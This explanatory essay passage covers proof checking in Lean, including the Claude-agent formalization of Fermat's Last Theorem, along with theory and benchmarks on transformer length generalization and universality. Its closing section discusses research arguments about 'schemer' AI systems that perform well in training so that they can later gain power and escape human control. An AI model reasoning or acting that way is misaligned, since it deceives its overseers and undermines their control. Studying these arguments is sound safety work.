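If a program can recognize right answers, the model doesn't need to produce them in a majority of attempts. If the model is right 40% of the time and the program rejects every wrong answer, the system needs 2.5 attempts on average to get a right one. Even a partial check can help, since a program that counted the checkers would have caught the typical errors of both o4-mini and GPT-5.2.

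In these puzzles, though, a program that can check whether a move follows the strategy could just as easily make the move. Exact checking is most useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check, and mathematical proofs are the clearest example. In the programming language Lean, all statements and proof steps are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic.

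In August 2026, Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and generated about six billion tokens. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

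The finished proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, many of which depend on long chains of others. If each theorem had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. The kernel keeps errors from accumulating because an agent can build only on results the kernel has accepted. A failed proof wastes time, but its errors do not reach later theorems.

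The startup Axiom Math has used Lean to check the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra, geometry and number theory that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code. The agents worked in parallel within a loose hierarchy and found their own tasks. Many of the results build on earlier ones, so the code had to preserve the connections between them, and the company was unsure at first whether this would work.

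### What a proof checker does not catch

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, a statement about all objects that satisfy contradictory conditions is true because no such objects exist. In the Lean community's online chat, Rute (2025) lists such inconsistent assumptions, added axioms and exploited quirks of the software among the ways a worthless proof can look convincing.

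The Claude agents therefore reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had settled by argument alone. The kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of the lemma, but those rejections would not have shown the agents that no proof existed.

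Some theorem names in the proof are also misleading. The theorems labelled "Ribet" and "Mazur", after the mathematicians who proved the general results, cover only the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. This does not weaken the final result, because a separate tool confirmed that the last theorem matches a reference statement written using only Lean's standard mathematical library. Errors of meaning in the intermediate definitions therefore cannot change what the agents proved.

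The checking software can also contain bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a few lines of code that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The code uses an option that lets Lean rely on the output of compiled code. For a request to extract one byte at an extremely distant position in a text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gave an empty one. These results contradict each other, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

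The bug was outside the kernel, and a list of the axioms behind the false proof includes an extra one for the compiled code. Anthropic's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not use this trick. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a separate bug in the kernel itself, from the summer of 2026, that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. To guard against such bugs, Anthropic also ran the proof through nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language.

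Pieces that have each been checked must also be checked together. During the run, the platform checked each proof against the statements it relied on, without rechecking their proofs. This could miss a circle of theorems that each depend on the next, so when the platform marked Fermat's theorem as proved, one agent described the theorem as awaiting an independent recheck. The team then recompiled all the theorems and built them as one project, which takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

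Finally, a checker cannot ensure that a system makes progress. Although Lean rejected bad proofs, the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to a platform with a shared map of all the theorems and their dependencies. Getting stuck is also a failure of universality, since a universal machine has to produce the answer whenever the program it simulates would halt.

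## Do trained models keep to the right procedure beyond their training lengths?

The universality proofs use transformer weights chosen by hand, whereas a deployed model gets its weights from training on examples of limited length. Suppose a model learns to simulate a Turing machine from runs in which the head never returns to a cell more than 50 steps after last changing it. The rule "look for the cell among the last 50 steps, and otherwise assume it still holds its input symbol" makes no errors in training. On longer runs, the rule fails the first time the head returns to a cell it last changed more than 50 steps earlier.

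A model with such a rule makes no errors up to a certain length and many beyond it, so its accuracy on short runs does not predict its accuracy on long ones. Voting across runs doesn't fix these errors, because every run applies the same wrong rule.

Length generalization means performing correctly at lengths beyond those used in training. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite an early experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits could generalize to 60, but more training examples made little difference past a certain point.

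### A language for what transformers can learn

Real training is hard to analyse mathematically, so theorists study an idealized learner. Huang, Yang and colleagues introduced one in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). The learner is given every example up to length n and picks a transformer that gets them all right, favouring simple ones. It considers only limited-precision transformers in which any effect of position depends on the distance between two tokens and vanishes beyond some distance. The learner generalizes if, once n is large enough, the transformer it picks is also right on much longer inputs.

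This learner succeeds on every task that a program in a small language called C-RASP can perform. Such a program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can check whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus closing ones stays between 0 and 4 throughout and ends at 0. In an extended version of the language, programs can also look a fixed number of tokens back.

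C-RASP cannot express a program that determines whether any given string has an even or odd number of 1s. A program can count the 1s, but no fixed set of comparisons separates every even count from every odd one. This task is also hard for real transformers. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), the tasks C-RASP can express very closely match those on which transformers generalize to longer inputs.

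### Why a longer trace may not be enough

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) extended this theory to models that write a trace. In this version, a C-RASP program chooses every next token, and the learner must predict each one correctly.

They prove that, with a finite vocabulary and standard position codes, such a program can solve only yes-or-no problems in TC0, however long its trace is. A single forward pass is already limited to TC0. Traces of unlimited length make transformers universal in principle, but that advantage disappears once the learner must generalize to any length.

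The proof works because a C-RASP program depends on its input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few tokens. For a 1,000-bit input, five counts can take at most 1,001⁵, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of values, while there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. Inputs with the same counts and last few tokens produce the same trace and answer, so a shallow circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer in a table whose size grows only as a fixed power of the input length.

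A trace can still help with problems inside TC0, including the even-ones problem. For a problem outside TC0, the theorem implies that the learner will keep failing for some choice of test lengths, but these may be far longer than the training lengths, so it does not rule out training on 30 steps and succeeding on 60. Two standard examples, evaluating logical formulas and combining rearrangements of five objects, are only conjectured to lie outside TC0.

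### Marking cells and logging changes

Two operations make Turing machines hard to simulate at any length: copying an arbitrary string and finding the latest value of a cell.

A model that writes out the whole tape after every step has to copy nearly all of it each time. To find its place in the version it is copying, it can search for the last few tokens it wrote, but these may appear more than once. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) uses traces of this kind, and its proof excludes machines that produce repeated sequences of a given length. This is a severe restriction, since any binary string of more than 1,033 symbols repeats some sequence of ten.

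The standard universality construction avoids copying by recording only what the machine does, but it then has to find the latest write to a cell. Counting the 1s and 0s written to the cell is not enough to identify the latest one. Writing 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves the cell at 0, and writing 0, 1, 0, 1 leaves it at 1, although both sequences contain two of each.

Kraus and colleagues solve both problems by changing the format of the trace. A unique marker token, which they call a signpost, identifies each tape cell. The trace then logs changes of value instead of values. If a cell started as 0, and the log contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1. In general, each symbol has a balance for each cell:

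balance = 1 if the cell started with this symbol, otherwise 0, + changes to the symbol − changes from it.

The cell's current symbol has a balance of 1, and every other symbol has a balance of 0.

One example is the erasing machine, which accepts some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. With markers, the input `01` becomes `0 m1 1 m2`. Each step takes four tokens: the state, the marker of the cell under the head, a separator and the change, if any.

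| Step | State | Marker | How the model recovers the symbol | Change logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take a 0 | m1 | started as 0, no changes: 0 | 0 to blank |
| 2 | run right | m2 | started as 1, no changes: 1 | none |
| 3 | run right | m3 | marker not in the input: blank | none |
| 4 | take a 1 | m2 | started as 1, no changes: 1 | 1 to blank |
| 5 | run left | m1 | started as 0, one change from 0 to blank: blank | none |
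| 6 | take a 0 | m2 | started as 1, one change from 1 to blank: blank | none; accept |

When the model reaches the separator, it recovers the symbol, looks up the state and symbol in the machine's rule table, logs the change and writes the next state. To move the head, it writes the next higher or lower marker, so it never has to add up the earlier moves. The run on 1,000 symbols would take about 2 million tokens, four times as many as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

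With this format, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. Jiang and colleagues had already obtained a similar guarantee, but with custom position codes. According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet used those codes to train language models. The marker method works with standard codes but needs a vocabulary that grows with the number of cells.

### Does the format help in practice?

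Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of length up to 30 or 50 and tested them on problems up to twice as long. They started the marker numbering at a random point in each training example to prepare the models for higher-numbered markers.

For the even-ones problem, an ordinary trace gives the answer so far after each bit. With E for even and O for odd, the trace for `0010100` is E E O O E E E. To write each letter, the model must find the corresponding bit in the input. A trace that records only changes is E O E. The model alternates the two letters until there is one more letter than there are 1s, so it only has to know the previous letter and compare two counts. Models trained on the changes-only trace generalized to twice the training length, while those trained on the ordinary trace failed.

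Markers clearly improved generalization on logical formulas such as "(NOT true) AND false". In the third task, which was to track five objects through a series of swaps, models with markers generalized to 1.7 times their training length of 30, and the results improved further when the models also logged changes. But when the researchers trained on up to 50 swaps, most of the models generalized poorly. They suspect that these models needed more training.

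A variant with only two kinds of object showed why both parts of the format matter. The objects repeat often in its traces, which makes it harder to retrieve the right one. Markers greatly reduced copying errors, but on longer problems the models still often updated the objects' locations incorrectly. Logging the changes kept both kinds of error rare.

The researchers trained seven versions of each model from different random starting points and reported the best three, chosen partly for their accuracy on problems longer than those in training. The results show that training can find a rule that generalizes, but they probably overstate how often it does.

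The same ideas helped three pretrained models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each model five worked examples and tested it on 100 problems at each of five lengths from 10 to 30, with ordinary numbers as markers. Markers generally improved accuracy on logical formulas and swaps, especially at longer lengths. Without them, the models sometimes stopped following the format and did worse than guessing.

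In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". The researchers supplied these comments, so the test shows that models can use a log of changes, but not that they can keep an accurate one themselves.

### The cost of a growing vocabulary

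Kraus and colleagues point out that a model with a fixed context window needs only finitely many markers, at most one for every two tokens in the window. A one-million-token window would need up to 500,000 markers, five times the size of a typical 100,000-token vocabulary. Each marker also needs its own vector in the model, so longer tapes need larger models. Under the distinction that Cui, Wei and He draw, the theorem is therefore about a scaling family.

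Writing the markers as ordinary numbers, as in the prompting tests, avoids the extra tokens. But digits are a finite vocabulary, so the TC0 limit applies again if the numbers can grow without bound. Ordinary training also differs from the idealized learner, and Kraus and colleagues leave open how ordinary training could find these solutions reliably.

### How long do training examples have to be?

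Even where the idealized learner is sure to succeed eventually, the guarantee does not specify how long the training examples must be. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a length that is always sufficient, even given a maximum size for a C-RASP program that performs the task. This holds even if the learner sees every string up to that length and fits them all perfectly.

Given an equation in whole numbers, the proof constructs a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the number of times each letter appears in it solves the equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation rejects every string of fewer than 1.9 billion letters, so no learner could distinguish it from a program that rejects everything by using only those shorter strings.

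If someone could calculate a sufficient training length, they could tell whether any such equation has a solution by running the equation's program on all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can tell whether a solution exists for every such equation.

For transformers with fixed precision, which correspond to a weaker version of C-RASP, there is a bound on how long the training strings need to be. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some tasks do need strings that long. These are worst cases. Much shorter strings are enough for simple tasks, such as learning whether a string has more a's than b's.

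### Current models on long procedures

Companies do not publish their models' training data, so outside researchers cannot tell exactly which lengths are new to a model. They can still look for a length at which accuracy falls sharply.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on one of the simplest possible tasks, counting identical items in a list, and found that accuracy collapsed as the lists grew. The median model lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as long as the longest list the model could count.

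If errors were independent, accuracy would decline much more slowly. With a constant error rate per item and 50% accuracy at 317 items, accuracy would be 80% at 102 items and would not fall to 20% until 736 items. The sudden collapse suggests that the models' method of counting stops working at a certain length.

Longer traces did not solve the problem. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, the typical model used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far models could count was zero. In 125 of 697 incorrect traces, the model listed items of its own and stopped at a round number. Two models also copied lists of identical items exactly up to 420 and 448 items, but left out or repeated parts of longer lists.

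The same kinds of model did far better when they could identify each step. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 items and GPT-5.6 Terra 115, but they ran a four-state automaton on inputs of up to 320 words with 88% and 97% accuracy, which did not collapse within the tested range. Dai and Fan explain that a trace can refer back to a distinctive word or line, but not to one of many identical items. Kraus and colleagues' markers give the trace distinctive points to refer back to.

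Other tests show a more gradual decline. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open-weight models explicit arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. That is much better than the less than 0.02% that a constant error rate per step would predict from the five-step result. But these averages combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard arithmetic. Accuracy was 35 percentage points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division, which can produce very large numbers. On longer procedures, the models skipped steps more often and gave readable answers less often.

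A correct answer does not prove that a model followed the procedure. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested problems that require 5 to 50 sequential steps and found that 14.5% of correct answers came from traces with incorrect intermediate reasoning.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) therefore tests predictions of both intermediate values and final outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort predicted 93% of short final outputs and 77% of long ones, but only about 65% of the program states at checkpoints. Without reasoning, its accuracy across all the tests fell from 75% to 25%. Reasoning traces greatly help the model predict what programs do, but they don't make it reliable.

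A harness can avoid length generalization by never giving the model a text longer than those it was trained on, as in the queue-based simulation that Gemini 1.5 Pro ran. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports that a Llama 4 model passed the same kind of test with its own prompt. The limits on learning long traces do not apply to such systems, because the model only has to handle a finite list of short cases.

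## When can a finite system be treated as a universal machine?

A strong reply to all these limits is that a laptop is also finite, and we rightly call it universal. The label is useful because a programmer with a correct program can rely on the laptop to run it correctly on inputs that nobody has tried.

A laptop has finite memory, but we can treat it as a universal machine for three reasons. The same program works unchanged when the owner adds memory, memory is cheap enough to add when a task needs it, and hardware errors are too rare to affect most results. All three are matters of degree, so we can ask how close a language model comes to each.

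### How a laptop earns the name

A programmer can write the erasing machine as a short program that uses one byte per tape cell. The same code needs about a kilobyte of memory for 1,000 symbols and about a gigabyte for a billion. Time is the tighter limit, since a billion symbols take about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 16 years at a billion steps per second. If the program runs out of memory, it normally stops with an error instead of giving a wrong answer, and the owner can run it again on a computer with more memory.

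Using more memory sometimes requires a small adjustment to the program. A program compiled for 32-bit addresses can refer to only about 4.3 billion bytes, however much memory the computer has. To use more, the programmer has to recompile it for 64-bit addresses, which reach about 18 billion gigabytes. Addresses need one more bit each time the memory doubles, much as position numbers do in the universality proofs. But recompiling is mechanical and doesn't change the program's logic, so a fair test should allow for adjustments of this kind.

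Long computations with checked results give a rough idea of how rare hardware errors are. The final build of the Fermat proof took nearly six hours on 96 processor cores, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ cycles if all the cores were busy and ran at about three billion cycles per second. The build succeeded, and a hardware error at an important point would probably have made it fail. One success can't establish an exact rate, and some errors have no effect. But damaging errors are probably much rarer than one per trillion cycles, since that rate would have produced about 6,000 of them during the build.

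Error correction contributes to this reliability. Server memory commonly stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit. This takes only an eighth more storage, whereas von Neumann's majority gates needed three copies of everything.

### How models and agents compare

The table compares a laptop with a bare model, a model that summarizes its context, and an agent that can store files and run code.

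| System | Does more memory help without other changes? | Is memory cheap? | Are errors rare enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | yes, apart from longer addresses | yes | yes |
| Bare model | in theory; only partly for trained models | no | no |
| Model with summaries of fixed maximum length | no | no | no |
| Agent with files and code | yes | yes | yes for running code, no for the model's decisions |

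A bare model's only memory is its context window. Li and Wang's constructed transformer can use a longer window if only its position codes are changed, much as a laptop can use added memory. Trained models are worse at using longer windows. GPT-5 scored almost zero on questions about pairs of lines in texts that filled about an eighth of its window, so a larger window would not have helped.

A context window is also an inefficient way to store information. A model with 32 layers that caches 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each layer uses 131,072 bytes of fast memory per token, although a choice among 100,000 tokens carries only about two bytes of information. A million tokens need 131 gigabytes, while the same text takes up a few megabytes on a disk. With ordinary attention, the model must process the whole cache again for every token it generates.

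GPT-4.1 mini got about one move in 1,000 wrong on Towers of Hanoi, even with the strategy in its prompt. A move takes much more work than a processor cycle, but even if a conventional program needed a million cycles per move, a generous estimate, the cycles in the Fermat build would be enough for six billion moves.

If a model's only record of its past is a summary of fixed maximum length, adding a disk doesn't let it retain more information about that past. Longer summaries would require a larger context window, because they take up space in it. Summaries are also less dependable than computer memory, which normally returns exactly what a program stored. A model reading its own summary usually can't identify what was left out.

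An agent with files can use a larger disk without changing its weights or instructions. But it needs a way to find its notes, because a list of a million file names could overflow a million-token window. If each folder has at most 100 entries, four levels of folders can hold 100 million files, and the agent reads at most 400 names to reach any of them.

The agent's reliability depends on how much of the work it leaves to code. Suppose a model makes five decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, and then a program carries out a billion steps. The task succeeds about 95% of the time. If the model carried out the steps itself with the same accuracy, it would have about a 50% chance of making an error within 69 steps. Code doesn't make the decisions more reliable, so an agent can still write the wrong program, misread the result or, like some of the vending machine agents, never look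 at its notes.

### Who deserves the credit?

Cui and colleagues observe that a system whose harness can run Python is universal regardless of the model. The harness could run the user's prompt as a Python program and ignore the model, so the system would still be universal if a random word generator replaced the model. On this view, it is correct to call such an agent universal, but its universality doesn't come from the model.

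Even when a system's universality depends on a language model, the model may do very little of the computing. A processor isn't universal without memory either, and nobody concludes that the memory does the computing. In Schuurmans's 2023 system, the software could not simulate the universal machine without the model, but the model handles only 29 simple cases, and a one-page table could replace it.

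Turing started from a person working with pencil and paper. A person can keep only a few numbers in mind but, given enough paper and time, can carry out any written procedure. We credit the computation to the person because the paper holds only what the person has written on it. Schuurmans's external memory plays the same role as the paper. A Python interpreter does more, and is closer to an assistant who follows any instructions exactly. Someone who can't do long division can still get the right quotient from a calculator, but only if they realize the problem calls for division.

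Like a universal machine, an agent needs someone or something to supply the right program. Li and Wang mention that a transformer could find one without understanding the task by running Levin's universal search, a method from the 1970s that tries all programs. The search gives a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the running time and checks every answer the programs produce. If some program of L bits finds a correct answer in t steps, the search finds one in roughly 2^L × t steps. Since 2^L is a constant for any given program, the search is as fast as the best possible algorithm on large problems, up to a constant factor.

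For a program of 1,000 bits, or only 125 characters of code, that factor is about 10³⁰¹. A model that writes a suitable program once per 100 attempts reduces it to about 100. This reduction is a better measure of the model's contribution than the universality of the whole system, because the search is also universal but would never finish.

Levin's search needs a program that can recognize a correct answer. For many tasks nobody has such a program, so the model must judge the results itself.

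### Universal priors and learned goals

Some forecasts about the goals of future AI systems depend on treating training as a search through programs. They are based partly on the Solomonoff prior, which assigns probabilities to programs before any evidence is seen. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains that the prior covers all Turing machines that output strings when run without input, and weights each by the length of its description. Every additional bit halves a program's weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that takes a second has the same weight as an equally long one that takes a trillion years.

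We can derive these weights by counting. Suppose all programs of exactly 1,000 bits are equally likely, and the machine ignores any bits it doesn't need. If a rule needs 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs carry out that rule. A rule that needs 110 bits has 2⁸⁹⁰ such programs. The shorter rule is therefore 1,024 times as likely.

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior could be "malign". If a universe has simple laws, a short program can simulate it, and the prior does not penalize the program's immense running time. Intelligent beings might evolve in the simulation, work out that someone was using the prior to make predictions, and control the program's output to influence those predictions. The argument remains disputed. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether it makes sense, while Wyeth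 (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was partly persuaded by it.

The forecasts about trained AI systems do not involve simulated universes, but some of them also favour short programs. They concern "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a version by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher:

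1. Treat a trained system as a model of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Assume that only the goal differs between candidates.
2. A system that directly wants what training rewards must have a fairly specific goal, such as following instructions honestly.
3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good performance in training helps it gain power for whatever it wants.
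4. Training can therefore find a simpler goal among the schemers. If training favours simple programs, it favours schemers.

A related argument relies on the number of possibilities rather than their length. The idea is that many goals would lead to scheming and few would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

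Carlsmith does not accept this inference as it stands. If schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each training step halved the number of remaining candidates, 100 steps would overcome the difference. He relies on a looser version, in which scheming should be taken seriously because many routes lead to it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that has goals, understands its own situation and is trained by the standard methods of the time.

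### Do counting arguments prove too much?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Its example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, so a vast number of functions give the right answers on those 992, and nearly all of them are wrong on most of the rest. If training picked among these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to add.

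They conclude that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less. They also object to any reliance on the Solomonoff prior, since no real system can compute it and neural networks are nothing like it.

Hubinger and others replied that the addition example counts functions when it should count programs or settings of the network's parameters. As in the example with 1,000-bit programs, a simple rule has far more implementations than a complicated one because it leaves more bits free. By this count, a rule for addition can easily have more implementations than a table of arbitrary answers, so the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize. Hubinger added that the Solomonoff prior was meant to expose this mistake, not to give a reason to expect deceptive systems.

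The reply is right about the addition example, but it also makes the forecast about schemers harder to support. Once some possibilities have more weight than others, counting them is not enough. Supporting the forecast also requires knowing which rules and goals are simple for a given kind of network under a given kind of training.

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many fewer parameters a model would need if it had a schemer's simpler goal. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to refer to one of them. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal needs at most about 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

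Carlsmith also doubts what the argument predicts. If training selected strongly for the simplest long-term goal, and that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained to collect gold coins could end up pursuing it. Most stories about scheming instead involve goals related to the training tasks. If those tasks make some goals easier to learn, they should do the same for the goals that developers intend.

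### What a trace changes

Belrose and Pope argue that scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard to build into networks that behave like collections of shallow ones. This objection is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because each link in the chain can have its own forward pass.

The other objection is that scheming uses extra computation. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal, and that computation could go to the task instead. Carlsmith imagines a model that performs at most 10,000 serial steps per input and uses ten of them, or 0.1%, for this reasoning. He compares that with a deliberately generous estimate that a simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, and concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

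Carlsmith notes that memory could let a model avoid repeating the reasoning in every pass, and a trace is a form of memory. If the model does this reasoning once in a trace of 1,000 tokens, the ten steps are only a millionth of the total, the same fraction as the saving in parameters. This doesn't help with checks that a schemer must keep making, such as whether it has a real chance to escape human control. People may also be able to see the reasoning in a trace, which is one reason Carlsmith suggests requiring models to plan in readable text.

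A chain-of-thought trace lets a model run a short rule for a long time. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger expects larger models to favour simpler algorithms because their greater computing power gives such algorithms more time to run. Longer traces could have the same effect. In this respect, a model with a trace resembles the universal machine behind the Solomonoff prior more than a single forward pass does.

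A chain-of-thought trace does not determine which rules a model learns. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but that is no reason to think the programs installed on it are the shortest ones for their jobs. Which programs it has depends on what people wrote and chose to install. Likewise, the rules in a model's weights depend on its architecture, training data and training method.

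A program of a few lines can count a list of any length, for example, yet every model in Dai and Fan's test lost count at some point, the best of them at 627 items. If training reliably found the shortest program, we would expect the models to have learned the general rule. A rule that is short in Python may take many parameters in a transformer, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But this is also a problem for the forecast, since any measure of program length depends on the language. The length of the shortest program differs by at most a constant between two universal languages, but Carlsmith is unsure whether such constants matter in this argument.

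Some evidence suggests that training favours a kind of simplicity. Carlsmith cites research by Mingard in which randomly chosen parameters produced simple functions more often than complicated ones, as measured by how well their outputs compress. That result concerns functions from inputs to outputs, and is far from showing that training favours simple goals.

A small change in training data can change which goal an agent learns. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin to random places in just a few percent of the training games fixed the problem, even though the range of possible goals was the same in both cases.

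### Priors that count time and memory

A prior that also accounts for time and memory is closer to real training. In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger said he preferred priors that limit total computation.

A limit on running time can be gradual or strict. A gradual limit, as in Levin's search, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A run of 10¹⁰⁰ steps adds only 332 bits, so a short program that simulates a universe might still score better than an ordinary program that is 400 bits longer. A strict limit on the number of steps would rule the simulation out.

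*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) analyses the strict version. The learner runs every program of a fixed length with limited memory and stops each one after a set number of steps. It gives more weight to programs that have predicted the data well. Its total prediction error, in bits, is at most the error of any program within these limits plus that program's length. For example, if a 10,000-bit program within the limits predicts everything perfectly, the learner's total error never exceeds 10,000 bits, however much data there is.

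Bushnaq derives a similar result for neural networks, replacing program length with the fraction of parameter settings that behave almost like a good predictor. This raises the question of whether a network that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory also has that machine's bias toward short programs. Bushnaq first expected this to hold for transformers with a trace but could not prove it.

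In the program version, a short program leaves some bits unused. These can take any value without affecting the result, which gives short programs their extra weight. In a transformer, however, unused parameters can interfere with the calculation. Bushnaq tried storing each bit of a program in an artificial neuron and switching off the neurons that a short program didn't need. But a neuron stays off only if some of its parameters stay within certain ranges, so those parameters are no longer free, and short programs gain less weight than they should.

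Even a proof would apply only to an idealized learner that weighs all possible parameter settings at once. Actual training starts from one setting and improves it in small steps, so its result can also depend on the path it takes.
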